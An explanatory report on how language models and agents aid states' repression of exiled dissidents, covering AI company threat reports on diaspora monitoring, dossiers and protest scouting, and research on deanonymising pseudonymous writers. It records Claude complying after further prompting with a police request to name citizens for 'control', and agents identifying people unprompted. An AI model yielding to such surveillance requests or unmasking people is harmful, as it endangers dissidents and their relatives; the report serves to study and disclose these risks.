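# How AI systems can amplify states' repression of exiled dissidents

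## What transnational repression is and whom it reaches

Transnational repression is the use of threats, violence or other acts by a government or its proxies to silence, punish or control its critics and diaspora in other countries. It includes murder, kidnapping, cancelling passports, arresting relatives, hacking phones and sending streams of abusive messages. Digital transnational repression is the part that governments carry out with digital tools, including monitoring, hacking, harassment and impersonation. Artificial intelligence mainly affects this digital part, because much of the work is reading, sorting, translating and writing.

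The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital spying on civil society, came across governments hacking exiles' devices in the late 2000s. Its director, Deibert (2026), recalls in *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*, written testimony for a Canadian parliamentary subcommittee, that no term for this kind of repression existed then.

### Definitions

Governments and researchers still have not agreed on a definition of transnational repression, and the definitions in use differ most over who can be a target. Freedom House, an American non-profit that keeps a database of cases, uses the narrowest. Its *Ten Findings from Ten Years of Data on Transnational Repression* describes tactics that governments use to "stifle dissent among political exiles in other countries". The Citizen Lab's *No Escape* (Aljizawi, Anstis and colleagues, 2024) describes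 states that try to "control and silence dissent outside their territory", which leaves open who the dissenter is. The European Parliament's resolution *Addressing transnational repression of human rights defenders* (November 2025) covers attacks and threats by states and their proxies against dissidents, political opponents, journalists, activists, human rights defenders and diaspora members. The means it lists range from targeted killings and abuse of extradition to digital surveillance, blackmail and threats against families.

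Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in *Collaboration and Resistance*, Freedom House's latest annual report, advise governments defining transnational repression not to list tactics, which change, or groups of victims, since any list may leave somebody out. The one limit they want is that the target should share a national connection with the state responsible. The European Parliament's later *Countering transnational repression* (2026), adopted in June, extends the definition to relatives and "support networks" and recognises that states also target people who help exiles and have no tie to the country concerned. It would cover a Belgian lawyer whom a foreign government threatens for representing its exiles, while Freedom House's definition would not. Schenkkan (2025), in *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression*, points out that this requirement of a national connection also keeps American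 and Israeli killings abroad out of Freedom House's data. Schenkkan, who used to direct special research at Freedom House, adds that repressive governments often cite those killings as their justification.

The digital form has its own definition at the Citizen Lab, where Aljizawi and colleagues apply the term when governments use digital technologies "to surveil, intimidate, and silence exiled and diaspora communities". They break it down into four technical methods:

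- surveillance of what people do and say online;
- interception, meaning the hacking of devices and accounts;
- intimidation and stigmatisation, through threats, harassment and the use of private or false information;
- disruption, for instance by flooding a website with traffic or filing false reports against an account.

The Parliament's 2025 text also includes censorship through takedown requests and the blocking of exile media, and it lists AI-powered technologies among the tools of repression.

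Whether transnational repression counts as foreign interference affects who handles a case. The Parliament says it does. Deibert prefers to separate it from interference in the usual sense, where one government meddles in another's affairs, because the real target is a person and the state pursuing that person may not care where they live. Calling it interference brings in security agencies and their secrecy. Some victims told the Citizen Lab that their host country's security service had treated them more as potential sources than as people in need of help.

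### The main methods

In its first global survey, published in 2021, Freedom House sorted the methods of transnational repression into four groups: direct attacks, the co-opting of other countries, mobility controls, and threats from a distance.

Direct attacks are the rarest and best-known form of transnational repression. Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in 2018. Canadian and American authorities have accused Indian agents of assassinating the Sikh activist Hardeep Singh Nijjar in Canada in 2023. In January 2025, armed men in Nairobi briefly abducted Maria Sarungi Tsehai, a critic of Tanzania's president, assaulted her and tried to get into her phone. Her movement blames Tanzanian security agents.

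Far more often, a government gets another state to act against its target. Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China in February 2025 although third countries had offered to take them, and a Thai deputy minister said this spared Thailand "retaliation from China". Kenya first denied and then admitted that its police had helped Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi in November 2024. Schenkkan writes that after the failed coup of 2016, Turkey's intelligence service had more than a hundred people linked to the Gülen movement abducted abroad and flew them home without legal process. An accusation of terrorism helps persuade the host state. By Freedom House's count, the target was accused of terrorism or extremism in more than 46 percent of cases between 2014 and 2024.

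States can also take a more bureaucratic route through Interpol, the organisation police forces use to share information. A member state asks Interpol for a Red Notice, which requests that other members locate and detain someone. Interpol generally presumes that these requests are reasonable, and a task force of 45 people reviews more than 10,000 Red Notices in an average year. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan describe the cases of two Salvadoran human rights lawyers in Spain. Interpol issued notices against them in May 2025 and later revoked the notices as politically motivated, but both lawyers still went through extradition proceedings before Spain gave them asylum in 2026.

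A state can restrict exiles' movement simply by having its consulates refuse to renew their passports. Exiles must then either give up travelling or deal with officials of the government they fled. Belarus does this to its citizens abroad, according to the European Parliament.

Threats from a distance are acts that a state can carry out from within its own territory. They include online surveillance, intimidation, and coercion by proxy, which is pressure on an exile through relatives or associates still in the home country. An Azerbaijani journalist in Norway told the Citizen Lab that the authorities had arrested her brothers in retaliation for her work. She went into debt to pay for their defence and support the family. Freedom House has called such tactics "everyday" transnational repression because they are easy for the state to use and therefore common.

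The groups overlap in practice. Before Khashoggi's murder, Saudi intelligence infected the phone of his confidant Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi activist living in Canada, with Pegasus, a commercial spyware. Deibert says this let the Saudis spend months following a conversation that both men believed was protected by encryption. An attacker can use digital surveillance to learn where a target lives, whom they trust and which relatives would be useful as hostages.

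### What the case counts measure

From 2014 to 2024, Freedom House recorded 1,219 incidents of transnational repression by 48 governments in 103 countries. China was responsible for 272 of them, or 22 percent. Ten governments, including China, Turkey, Tajikistan, Russia, Egypt, Cambodia and Iran, were responsible for nearly 80 percent. The European Parliament also names Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Eritrea as perpetrators. Journalists were targeted in 124 incidents. People of Muslim origin were targeted in 64 percent of all incidents, partly because of China's pursuit of Uyghurs.

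Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan add 126 incidents for 2025. More than three quarters were detentions (49) or unlawful deportations (48). Afghanistan, Benin, Georgia, Kenya, Tanzania and Zimbabwe entered the database as perpetrators for the first time, bringing the number of governments to at least 54. The total is now 1,375 incidents, 30 more than the previous total plus the 2025 cases, so Freedom House must have added older incidents too.

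These numbers are a poor guide to trends. The yearly count rose from 125 in 2023 to 160 in 2024, then fell to 126, and a few mass operations can change it substantially. In July 2024, for example, Uganda had 36 activists forcibly taken from a training course in Kenya. The database also depends on what journalists, civil society groups and international bodies make public. Schenkkan, who helped build it, declines to say that transnational repression has increased, because part of the apparent growth may come from people paying more attention.

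The larger problem for a study of AI is that the database covers only direct, physical incidents. Freedom House's *More Than 20 Percent of the World’s Governments Engage in Transnational Repression* (2024) acknowledges that much of the repression happens online and that the recorded incidents are probably a small fraction of the whole. A government could send ten times as many threatening messages as the year before without changing the count, unless someone was jailed or injured. These sources contain no comparable count of digital cases, and one would be hard to build because many targets do not report attacks, out of fear for their families or distrust of the police, and the attacks are often difficult to trace to a state.

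### What it does to the people it reaches

Most of what researchers know about the digital side therefore comes from interviews. For its first study of this kind, the Citizen Lab interviewed only 18 activists and dissidents in Canada, in 2020 and 2021. They came from places including Syria, Saudi Arabia, Tibet, Hong Kong and Rwanda. The resulting report, *Psychological and Emotional War* (2022), concluded that digital targeting seriously harmed their ability to work for human rights in their home countries. Its title comes from a Saudi activist's description of being targeted.

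For the much larger 2024 study, Aljizawi and colleagues interviewed 85 women between August 2022 and March 2024, including trans women and non-binary people in that category. They came from 24 countries and lived in 23. Thirteen were from Iran, 13 from China (ten of them Uyghurs), ten from Russia and ten from Azerbaijan. Most of the interviewees were human rights defenders or journalists.

Exiled dissidents described exhaustion, sleeplessness, anxiety and depression. Many feared physical attack even in Western democracies. A Uyghur organiser in the United States was able to ignore slurs until trolls posted her home address. The pressure eventually led to a panic attack that put her in hospital. An Iranian campaigner in Britain said that smears had led her to consider suicide.

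Women became isolated from their families and from other exiles. They cut back contact with relatives to protect them, and most of the Uyghur interviewees had not heard from their families for years. Women also grew suspicious of new acquaintances, and a Rwandan activist stopped dating men for fear that her government had sent them. Other exiles kept away from the women. A witness of the camps in Xinjiang, now in the Netherlands, said, "Even taking a picture with me is a crime." One Uyghur activist lost her invitation to a wedding after police from her home town in China contacted the hosts and said she was an unacceptable guest.

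Self-censorship is harder to observe, but several interviewees described their own. An exiled Iranian journalist compared the expectation of another wave of abuse to the "red lines" that limit the press in Iran, and found herself respecting them as she wrote. Some women moved from public speaking to research or work behind the scenes. An Azerbaijani human rights defender gave up altogether after two decades. Others took the attacks as proof that their work was having an effect and carried on.

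The researchers found participants through their own contacts, referrals and publicly reported cases, and they did not verify individual incidents or establish who was behind them. An interviewee who suspected her government may have been targeted by one of its private supporters. Most participants were still active, so the sample probably misses many people whom threats had already silenced, as the researchers warn. The study cannot show how often targets withdraw, and because it included no men, it cannot by itself show how much worse women fare. It does establish that an attack can make a person stop writing or lose her friends even if it is not physical and cannot be proven to be the work of a state.

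### The labour behind a digital campaign

Repressing a whole diaspora, rather than a handful of prominent exiles, used to require a lot of skilled staff. Somebody had to read what exiles posted in Uyghur, Persian or Tigrinya and write to them in language that sounded natural to a native speaker. Analysts had to assemble scattered facts into a dossier, a structured file on one person's identity, contacts, views, whereabouts and points of pressure. Engineers had to build the tools that collected posts or broke into phones. Schenkkan describes earlier surveillance of dissidents abroad as "labor-intensive, specialized work", with a firm limit on how many people a state could follow at a time.

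Spyware firms removed part of that limit, without any help from language models, by selling the engineers' work ready-made. Noura Aljizawi, the first author of the 2024 study, told The Fuller Project, a news organisation that reports on women, that a government which once had to pay an agent to follow and photograph a woman can now buy software to hack her phone or computer for as little as $70. Schenkkan wrote in 2025 that even states with little capacity could monitor exiles at scale if they had basic tools for scraping and analysing data. The fair baseline for judging uplift, meaning how much more an actor can do with AI than with the means it would otherwise have, is therefore a state that can already buy spyware and scraping tools, since only the poorest services still depend on agents to follow and photograph people.

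Explaining what AI adds requires four terms. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that can read, summarise, translate and write on request. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a browser or code to carry out multi-step tasks. An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers, outside the developer's control. Open-source intelligence is information about people or events compiled from publicly available material, and is unrelated to open-weight models.

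The first of these can take over much of the linguist's work and some of the analyst's, and agents can do some of the engineer's. Deibert regards it as certain that AI will increase the scale, speed and precision of transnational repression, but the evidence so far is patchy. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026), a survey of the field for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, mixes documented cases with hypothetical ones and acknowledges that it lacks examples for some uses. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a model helped produce an abusive post or a well-informed threat. The company that runs the model sometimes can, so much of the direct evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI companies publicly describe misuse they found and stopped on their own services. These companies can see what a user asked the model to do, but generally not what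 happened to the exile afterwards.

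## Monitoring diaspora communities and writing dossiers with language models

Monitoring a diaspora involves roughly the same steps with or without AI. Someone collects posts and news, translates them, sorts the authors by politics and location, judges how sensitive the material is, writes a dossier or a briefing, and passes it to an official. Since 2025, two AI companies have published cases in which people doing this work used their models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described Chinese users who wanted help with monitoring tools. In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a threat report on surveillance operations it had found on its service between January and July. Four of them consisted mainly of monitoring, and Anthropic links three of these to the Chinese state and the fourth to a commercial vendor.

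### OpenAI's cases from 2025

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (February 2025) concerns a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users worked office hours in mainland China and wrote their prompts in Chinese, apparently by hand. One of their main tasks was to write what looked like sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", a tool meant to take in posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit. According to the pitches, it searched for conversations about Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations, and sent the results to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

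OpenAI could not verify these claims, and a vendor has reason to exaggerate them. OpenAI never saw the tool running on its own models. The code that one account was debugging mostly referred to a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 for the analysis. Firmer evidence of an interest in exiles comes from the screenshots of English-language documents that the users gave ChatGPT to translate and analyse, some of which announced Uyghur rights protests in Western cities. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said the company had not uncovered an AI-powered surveillance tool of this kind before, according to *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (Metz, 2025) in The New York Times.

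OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes two more proposals. One user, supposedly working for a government client, asked for promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for ethnic, religious and political content and what the user called extremist speech. Another, probably connected to a government body, asked for a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by people classed as high-risk and Uyghur-related. The proposal did not define that category. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that a Chinese government body had used either system.

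Other users asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question. OpenAI judged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that such uses appeared to be individual rather than institutional.

In the operations that Anthropic reported a year later, users had Claude do much of the monitoring itself, often every day. The two companies were looking at different users, and each chose which cases to publish, so comparing their reports cannot show whether state practice changed in the meantime.

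### Collecting posts and news

In several of these operations, other software or staff gathered the material before a language model processed it. In an operation against Uyghurs in Syria, the actor used separate infrastructure to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, then used Claude to analyse them. An Iranian unit likewise used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets.

AI agents can also do some of the collection. A Chinese municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to scrape web pages, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. One account the unit tracked was "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which an overseas dissident uses to publish protest footage and censored news from inside China.

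People still choose which sources to monitor. At a local state security bureau, an automated system went through an existing list of civil society outlets before producing each report. A group not on the list would presumably have been missed by this part of the collection, however much it published.

### Translation and small languages

An analyst who reads only Chinese can use a language model to translate every Tibetan or Uyghur post without waiting for a linguist, then decide which are worth reading. The analyst can also search forums and chat groups whose members relied on few outsiders understanding their language.

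A translation request seldom looks harmful on its own. OpenAI puts translation in a "gray zone" of requests that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context, so the published cases probably leave out much of the abusive translation.

A diaspora community is more exposed to AI monitoring when models handle its language well. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models in China performed poorly in the country's minority languages. The market for models in these languages is small, since China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans in a population of 1.4 billion, and not all of them use their own language. Because the models are weak in these languages, China's automated censorship cannot filter what millions of people post in them.

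The Chinese state is funding work to close this gap. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing that develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. Its stated aim is to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would monitor online discussion, analyse sentiment and warn decision-makers early. The laboratory says the platform would cover China's minority regions and countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure and trade programme. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, and there are Tibetan communities in India and Nepal, so the platform could reach exiles as well as people in China.

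It is unclear whether China already uses AI to monitor exiles' posts. An interview in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) asserts that China is extending its minority-language monitoring software to the Tibetan and Uyghur diasporas. Ryan and colleagues call their evidence of monitoring abroad "necessarily partial". It consists mostly of research plans, funding and official statements, and it shows an intention to monitor exiles but does not document a system that reads their posts.

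The development of the models is easier to follow. In June 2025 the authorities in Lhasa announced a project to promote Tibetan language models, citing the city's "long-term stability" as one purpose. That September, the Tibet branch of the state telecoms company China Mobile advertised for a contractor to move a Tibetan model onto Huawei servers. Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025) reported in December that China had announced a Tibetan model the month before and still had to register it with regulators. Some of the research is open to anyone, and a school could use it as easily as a police force. Zhuang and Sun (2025), in *CUTE*, presented what they call the largest open-source Uyghur and Tibetan dataset in China, along with a Llama model adapted to both languages.

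The best recent measurements come from Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, who tested 14 models in Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian. In text classification, where a model assigns a passage to one of seven categories, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored about 86 out of 100 in both Tibetan and Uyghur. Results for translation to and from Chinese varied much more:

| Model | Tibetan | Uyghur |
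|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.3 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.9 | 45.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.8 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4.8 | 3.2 |

These scores measure how closely a model's output matches a reference translation, so they are not percentages of correct sentences. The bottom row is the model named in the Qianyue tool's code. These results suggest it could hardly have read Uyghur or Tibetan posts without a separate translation system. But DeepSeek ranked first in Tibetan, which suggests that ASPI's low opinion of commercial models no longer holds for every task. The strongest models in the test date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

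No model scored above 49 out of 100 on open-ended questions about Tibetan culture. A model might therefore recognise that a Tibetan post is about religion but miss an allusion that any Tibetan reader would catch.

Better translation helps both the speakers of a language and those who monitor them. Li and colleagues present their benchmark as a way to narrow the digital divide for minority languages, and they do not test monitoring. But they list an affiliation with what appears to be a centre at Minzu University that, according to Ryan and colleagues, has received state funding for minority-language opinion monitoring.

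### Sorting people by politics and place

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region, a case the company calls GTG-54009. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and had it return each poster's demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), location and political leaning, with a confidence rating for every finding. The system also recorded where diaspora users were and whether they supported or opposed the government.

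Claude used this material to write briefings in formal Arabic, in the style of official government communications. The briefings broke down sentiment by Gulf nationality and recommended counternarratives. Anthropic infers that the intended customers were Arabic speakers in the Gulf.

The developers chose the categories, and Claude applied them to people who did not know they were being sorted. It could easily misclassify someone who quotes a slogan to mock it. Anthropic reports no test of how often the labels were right, and a model's confidence rating for its own answer does not measure its error rate.

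Anthropic attributes the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting on its behalf. It gives no confidence level but notes that the platform closely resembles an S2T product described in a brochure. The journalism network Forbidden Stories found the brochure among leaked Colombian military files and reported on it in February 2023. Anthropic says the brochure also offered fake accounts for infiltrating private groups, followed by phishing and device hacking.

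Anthropic caught the platform at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used those later steps against real targets before the ban. The user had also prepared more than 255 synthetic accounts, but Anthropic does not conclude that anyone had put them into operation.

### Scoring political sensitivity

The next step is to decide which items deserve an official's attention. In operation GTG-14022, a China-based actor told Claude to play a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" serving the Chinese government. Claude received 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day from social media and major Western and Taiwanese outlets. It scored each item for political sensitivity and rewrote it as a restricted briefing for officials.

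The actor required "Taiwan government" to be changed to "Taiwan authorities" and phrases such as "human rights violations" to be put in scare quotes. The briefings listed dissidents, diaspora communities, religious organisations, student and labour activists and foreign media as threats to political stability. Some briefings recommended action by particular ministries, or enforcement measures that only a state could take.

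Claude let the actor produce a translated, scored and uniformly worded briefing every day without a team of writers. The operation did not depend on handling huge volumes of text, since a single analyst could read 30 articles in a day. Claude generated the documents with little human intervention, following an operating manual that the actor kept up to date. Anthropic saw no new capability in the case but found it notable because the actor had made Claude part of a bureaucratic routine.

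The scores also depended heavily on the people who wrote the instructions. Claude applied the state's idea of what counts as a threat, so a high score is not independent evidence that an exile group was dangerous or even influential. China's domestic censorship handles huge volumes of material, but software still cannot do it alone. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and found that companies relied on human reviewers for cultural and political judgement. Monitoring exiles probably requires similar judgement, though neither AI company describes how much checking the operators did.

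Anthropic has medium confidence that the actor was a contractor working for government clients, and thinks those clients probably belonged to the state security or propaganda apparatus. It has high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor. It does not report that any ministry acted on a recommendation.

### Writing the dossier

A dossier on one person can stay useful for years, long after a daily briefing is out of date. In the case labelled GTG-14020, a group of accounts used Claude to compile dossiers on religious figures across Asia and in the Chinese diaspora. The targets included Catholic cardinals, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, members of the Tibetan administration in exile, and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China has banned) and its affiliated media. Some targets were private citizens, including an instructor at a college affiliated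 with Falun Gong.

The operator supplied sources in several languages and a set of Chinese templates. Each template had spaces for the target's China-related activities, scandals and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles". Anthropic explains that the United Front Work Department, a Communist Party body that co-opts or pressures groups outside the party, uses this term for exploitable leverage. Claude translated, summarised, drafted and formatted. The operator instructed it to write from "China's standpoint", describe the Tibetan exile administration as illegal and separatist, and call Falun Gong an "evil cult".

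The files recorded birth dates, birthplaces, immigration dates and social media handles. The actor also gathered floor plans, pictures of facades and structural diagrams of religious buildings. Many such details are harmless separately and may already be public, but they can be dangerous together because police can use a birthplace and an immigration date to work out where to start looking for relatives.

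According to Anthropic, a religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts has shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. This claim is hard to assess. The report's detailed account describes one operator running four workstreams, but it does not explain how Anthropic learned of the earlier staffing or what counts as an investigation. The definition matters because filling in a template from a few web pages is much less work than a proper inquiry into somebody's life.

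Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, similarly says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI has made state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The operators did not need the strongest models. All the surveillance cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, not the newer Fable or Mythos.

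Anthropic believes the accounts were linked to an intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government, but it does not say how confident it is. The targets matched the priorities of China's religious affairs and united front bodies, and one user said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. The company does not report that anyone used the leverage in these dossiers against a target.

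### Passing the results to officials

The clearest evidence that material reached security officials comes from GTG-14021, a label for three linked operations. In one, the cyber police unit sent daily reports to its supervisors. In another, someone at a police academy had Claude name ten private citizens in China for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Claude at first refused to produce the report but complied after further prompting.

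The third operation, at the local state security bureau, targeted exiles most directly. Claude produced a daily "situational awareness" briefing on overseas dissidents and civil society groups in a government template. Across the three operations, the targets included prominent Hong Kong democrats, organisers of commemorations of the Tiananmen massacre, and Uyghur advocacy groups. The reports presented Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and major human rights organisations as hostile forces. The bureau wrote up the procedure in a manual that included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the state. This was more systematic than the individual experiments OpenAI had described a year earlier, although it involved only one bureau.

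The bureau also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey, and details of screenings by the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. Anthropic calls this pre-operational intelligence, meaning the scouting of a location before an operation, and considers it the most serious part of the case.

The request for a march's route is alarming in combination with profiles of individual activists, because an agent who has both can photograph or approach a particular person in the crowd. It would be less alarming on its own, since organisers usually publish the route so that people can join, and an official might want it just to complete a report. Anthropic does not report that anyone was sent to these events, or that an attack or arrest followed.

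Anthropic bases the attribution on what it "believes" about the cyber police unit and on links it found between that unit and the other two users. It again gives no graded confidence level. Two of the three operations shared an exit point on a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. This is weak evidence by itself, because many customers can share an exit.

Officials can act on such a briefing without sending anyone abroad, since a name and a home town may be enough to threaten a dissident's relatives. *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate* (Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues, 2026), a Citizen Lab submission to Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board, describes threats against relatives in China as a specific feature of how the Chinese government monitors its diaspora.

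## Linking accounts and locating people from public traces

Many exiles write under a pseudonym, so a government that wants to put pressure on their relatives must first identify the writer. The information it needs is often already public. Over a few years, an anonymous writer might mention a former school, use a dialect word for a dish and describe the weather on the day of a local festival. Somebody has to find these remarks among thousands of posts and combine them, and few security services would have an analyst spend days doing this for a minor critic.

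Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which accompanied the company's September threat report, makes the same point about intelligence work in general. What protects many people is "not secrecy so much as cost", because the data that could identify them is online, cheap to buy or already in a hostile agency's files.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) call this protection "practical obscurity". Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can identify a person. A postcode, birth date and gender are enough to identify 87 percent of Americans, and in the 2000s two computer scientists matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named profiles on a film website. These methods needed structured data, such as a table of ratings, whereas language models can work from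 ordinary prose.

### Hits and false alarms

A tool for identifying people can miss someone it should find or point to the wrong person. Recall is the share of the people sought that the tool finds. Precision is the share of the people it flags who are correct matches. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

Suppose a state screens 50,000 accounts in a diaspora, of which 500 belong to activists. Its tool flags 90 percent of the activists' accounts (its recall) and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others (its false-positive rate). That makes 450 activists' accounts and 990 others, so precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to activists, is 31 percent, and F1 is 0.46. Precision is low despite the low false-positive rate because the other accounts outnumber activists' accounts by 99 to 1. To reach 90 percent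 precision at the same recall, the state would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1 percent.

Even the imprecise tool saves labour, because analysts can check 1,440 accounts far more easily than 50,000. If they skip the check, the police may question the relatives of hundreds of people who never took part in politics.

### Linking accounts

Account linking means working out which accounts on different platforms belong to the same person. To test models on it, Anthropic generated artificial WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook content about two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. The 200 tasks (68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard) varied in the number of accounts and the strength of the evidence connecting them. The models had to link the accounts and classify the people behind them as targets of interest, close associates who might be useful indirectly,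 or bystanders.

Anthropic scored both parts by F1, and Claude Mythos Preview came first on both. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, linked accounts about as well as the best models on the easy and medium tasks. It did worse than them on the hard tasks, which had more irrelevant material and people of interest who took more care to hide. An exile's precautions may still make a difference, at least against this model. Kimi K3 matched two newer Claude models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, at classifying people.

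The median task contained about 37,000 words. Anthropic estimates that a human analyst would need about 2.5 hours to read that much, and far longer to analyse it systematically. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes on average to produce its assessment. Anthropic gives no scores for human analysts on these tasks, so the comparison covers speed but not accuracy. The artificial posts were also repetitive and unnatural in places, and Anthropic treats the results as a guide to how models differ, not to how well they would do on real accounts.

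Anthropic reports that the actor in the operation against Uyghurs in Syria used Claude to match identities across platforms, map people's networks and locate particular individuals. The company does not report how many of the matches were correct.

### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Because a guess about a truly anonymous user is hard to check, Lermen and colleagues used the real accounts of 338 people on Hacker News, a technology forum, who had openly linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They had a language model strip out names, links and handles, and an AI agent then searched the web for the person behind each remaining description. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 (67 percent) and got 25 wrong, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues say the same work could take a human investigator hours.

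The researchers also tried the agent on scientists who really were anonymous, in interviews about AI that Anthropic had redacted and released. Among 33 who discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers judged these matches by hand and could not fully verify them.

For searches through very large groups, the team built a method with four stages:

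1. A language model extracts identifying details from a user's posts, such as jobs, interests and incidental remarks.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and finds the candidates whose numbers are most similar.
3. A language model compares the leading candidates and picks the best match, or none.
4. The system gives each match a confidence score, so that the operator can throw out the weak ones.

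The researchers searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 percent of the answers were right, the method found 45.1 percent of the owners. An adaptation of the old Netflix technique found 0.1 percent, and the embedding search alone found 4.4 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from the third stage, where the model does the work an investigator used to do.

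Being one of many candidates gives a person limited protection. As the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates, recall at 90 percent precision fell only from 68.3 to 55.2 percent. How much a person has written matters more. In another test, the team matched Reddit users across film forums using only their opinions of films. Recall at 90 percent precision was 3.1 percent for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

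In all these tests the person sought really was among the candidates, which an intelligence service cannot assume. Lermen and colleagues allow for this with a formula:

Precision = π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

π is the share of the people sought who have a match, and TPR is recall. FMR is the share of people with a match for whom the tool returns the wrong account, and FPIR is the share of people without a match for whom it returns any account. The example of the 500 activists is the same calculation with π = 0.01, TPR = 0.9, FMR = 0 and FPIR = 0.02.

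The researchers used data from another Reddit test to calculate how the system would perform if only one person in 10,000 had a match. If it answered only when its confidence was very high, it could still find about 9 percent of the people who had a match, and 90 percent of its matches would be correct. An operator can therefore keep false alarms low, but will miss most of the people sought.

The recall figures probably overstate the danger to a careful exile, because people who link a forum account to LinkedIn are not hiding. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this bias but argue that a well-calibrated attacker should not make more wrong guesses about ordinary users. However, the experiments may understate what a government could do, because it can compare posts with school, passport and family records that the researchers did not have.

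In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the Netflix data, using the sparsest version of the problem. The agents recovered 79.2 percent of identities, compared with 56.0 percent for a classical matching method. In other tests, agents sometimes identified people during harmless tasks without being asked.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, wrote 822 synthetic interviews around public facts about real people and instructed models to name the interviewee. The five best set-ups, all with web search, identified 47 to 48 percent of the interviewees. Two of them used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, so a state could run the same search without any AI company seeing it. Three open-weight models named 15 to 28 percent without web search, relying on what they had retained from training. When the six strongest set-ups with search gave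 a name with high confidence, it was correct 89 to 97 percent of the time. The people in the study had all volunteered their identities on Reddit and had pages about them online, so these figures do not measure the risk to the average person.

### Removing the clues

The usual way to anonymise a text is to mask names, places and other labelled items. Wen and Li tested this and several other defences on 143 of their interviews, all of which at least one model had already solved, which is why the starting figure is so high.

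| Change to the interview | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Names and similar items masked | 62.0% |
| Names masked and text paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Passages that a trained model marks as identifying removed | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |

Masking did little to hide speakers' identities because the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a time span. After masking, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3 percent of the interviews. False details worked better, but several models detected the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and still gave the right name.

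Wen and Li got the lowest average, 21.6 percent, by instructing the models to respect privacy. The instruction offers little protection against a hostile government, which would leave it out. In 37 percent of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it, so the instruction sometimes hid an identification without preventing it.

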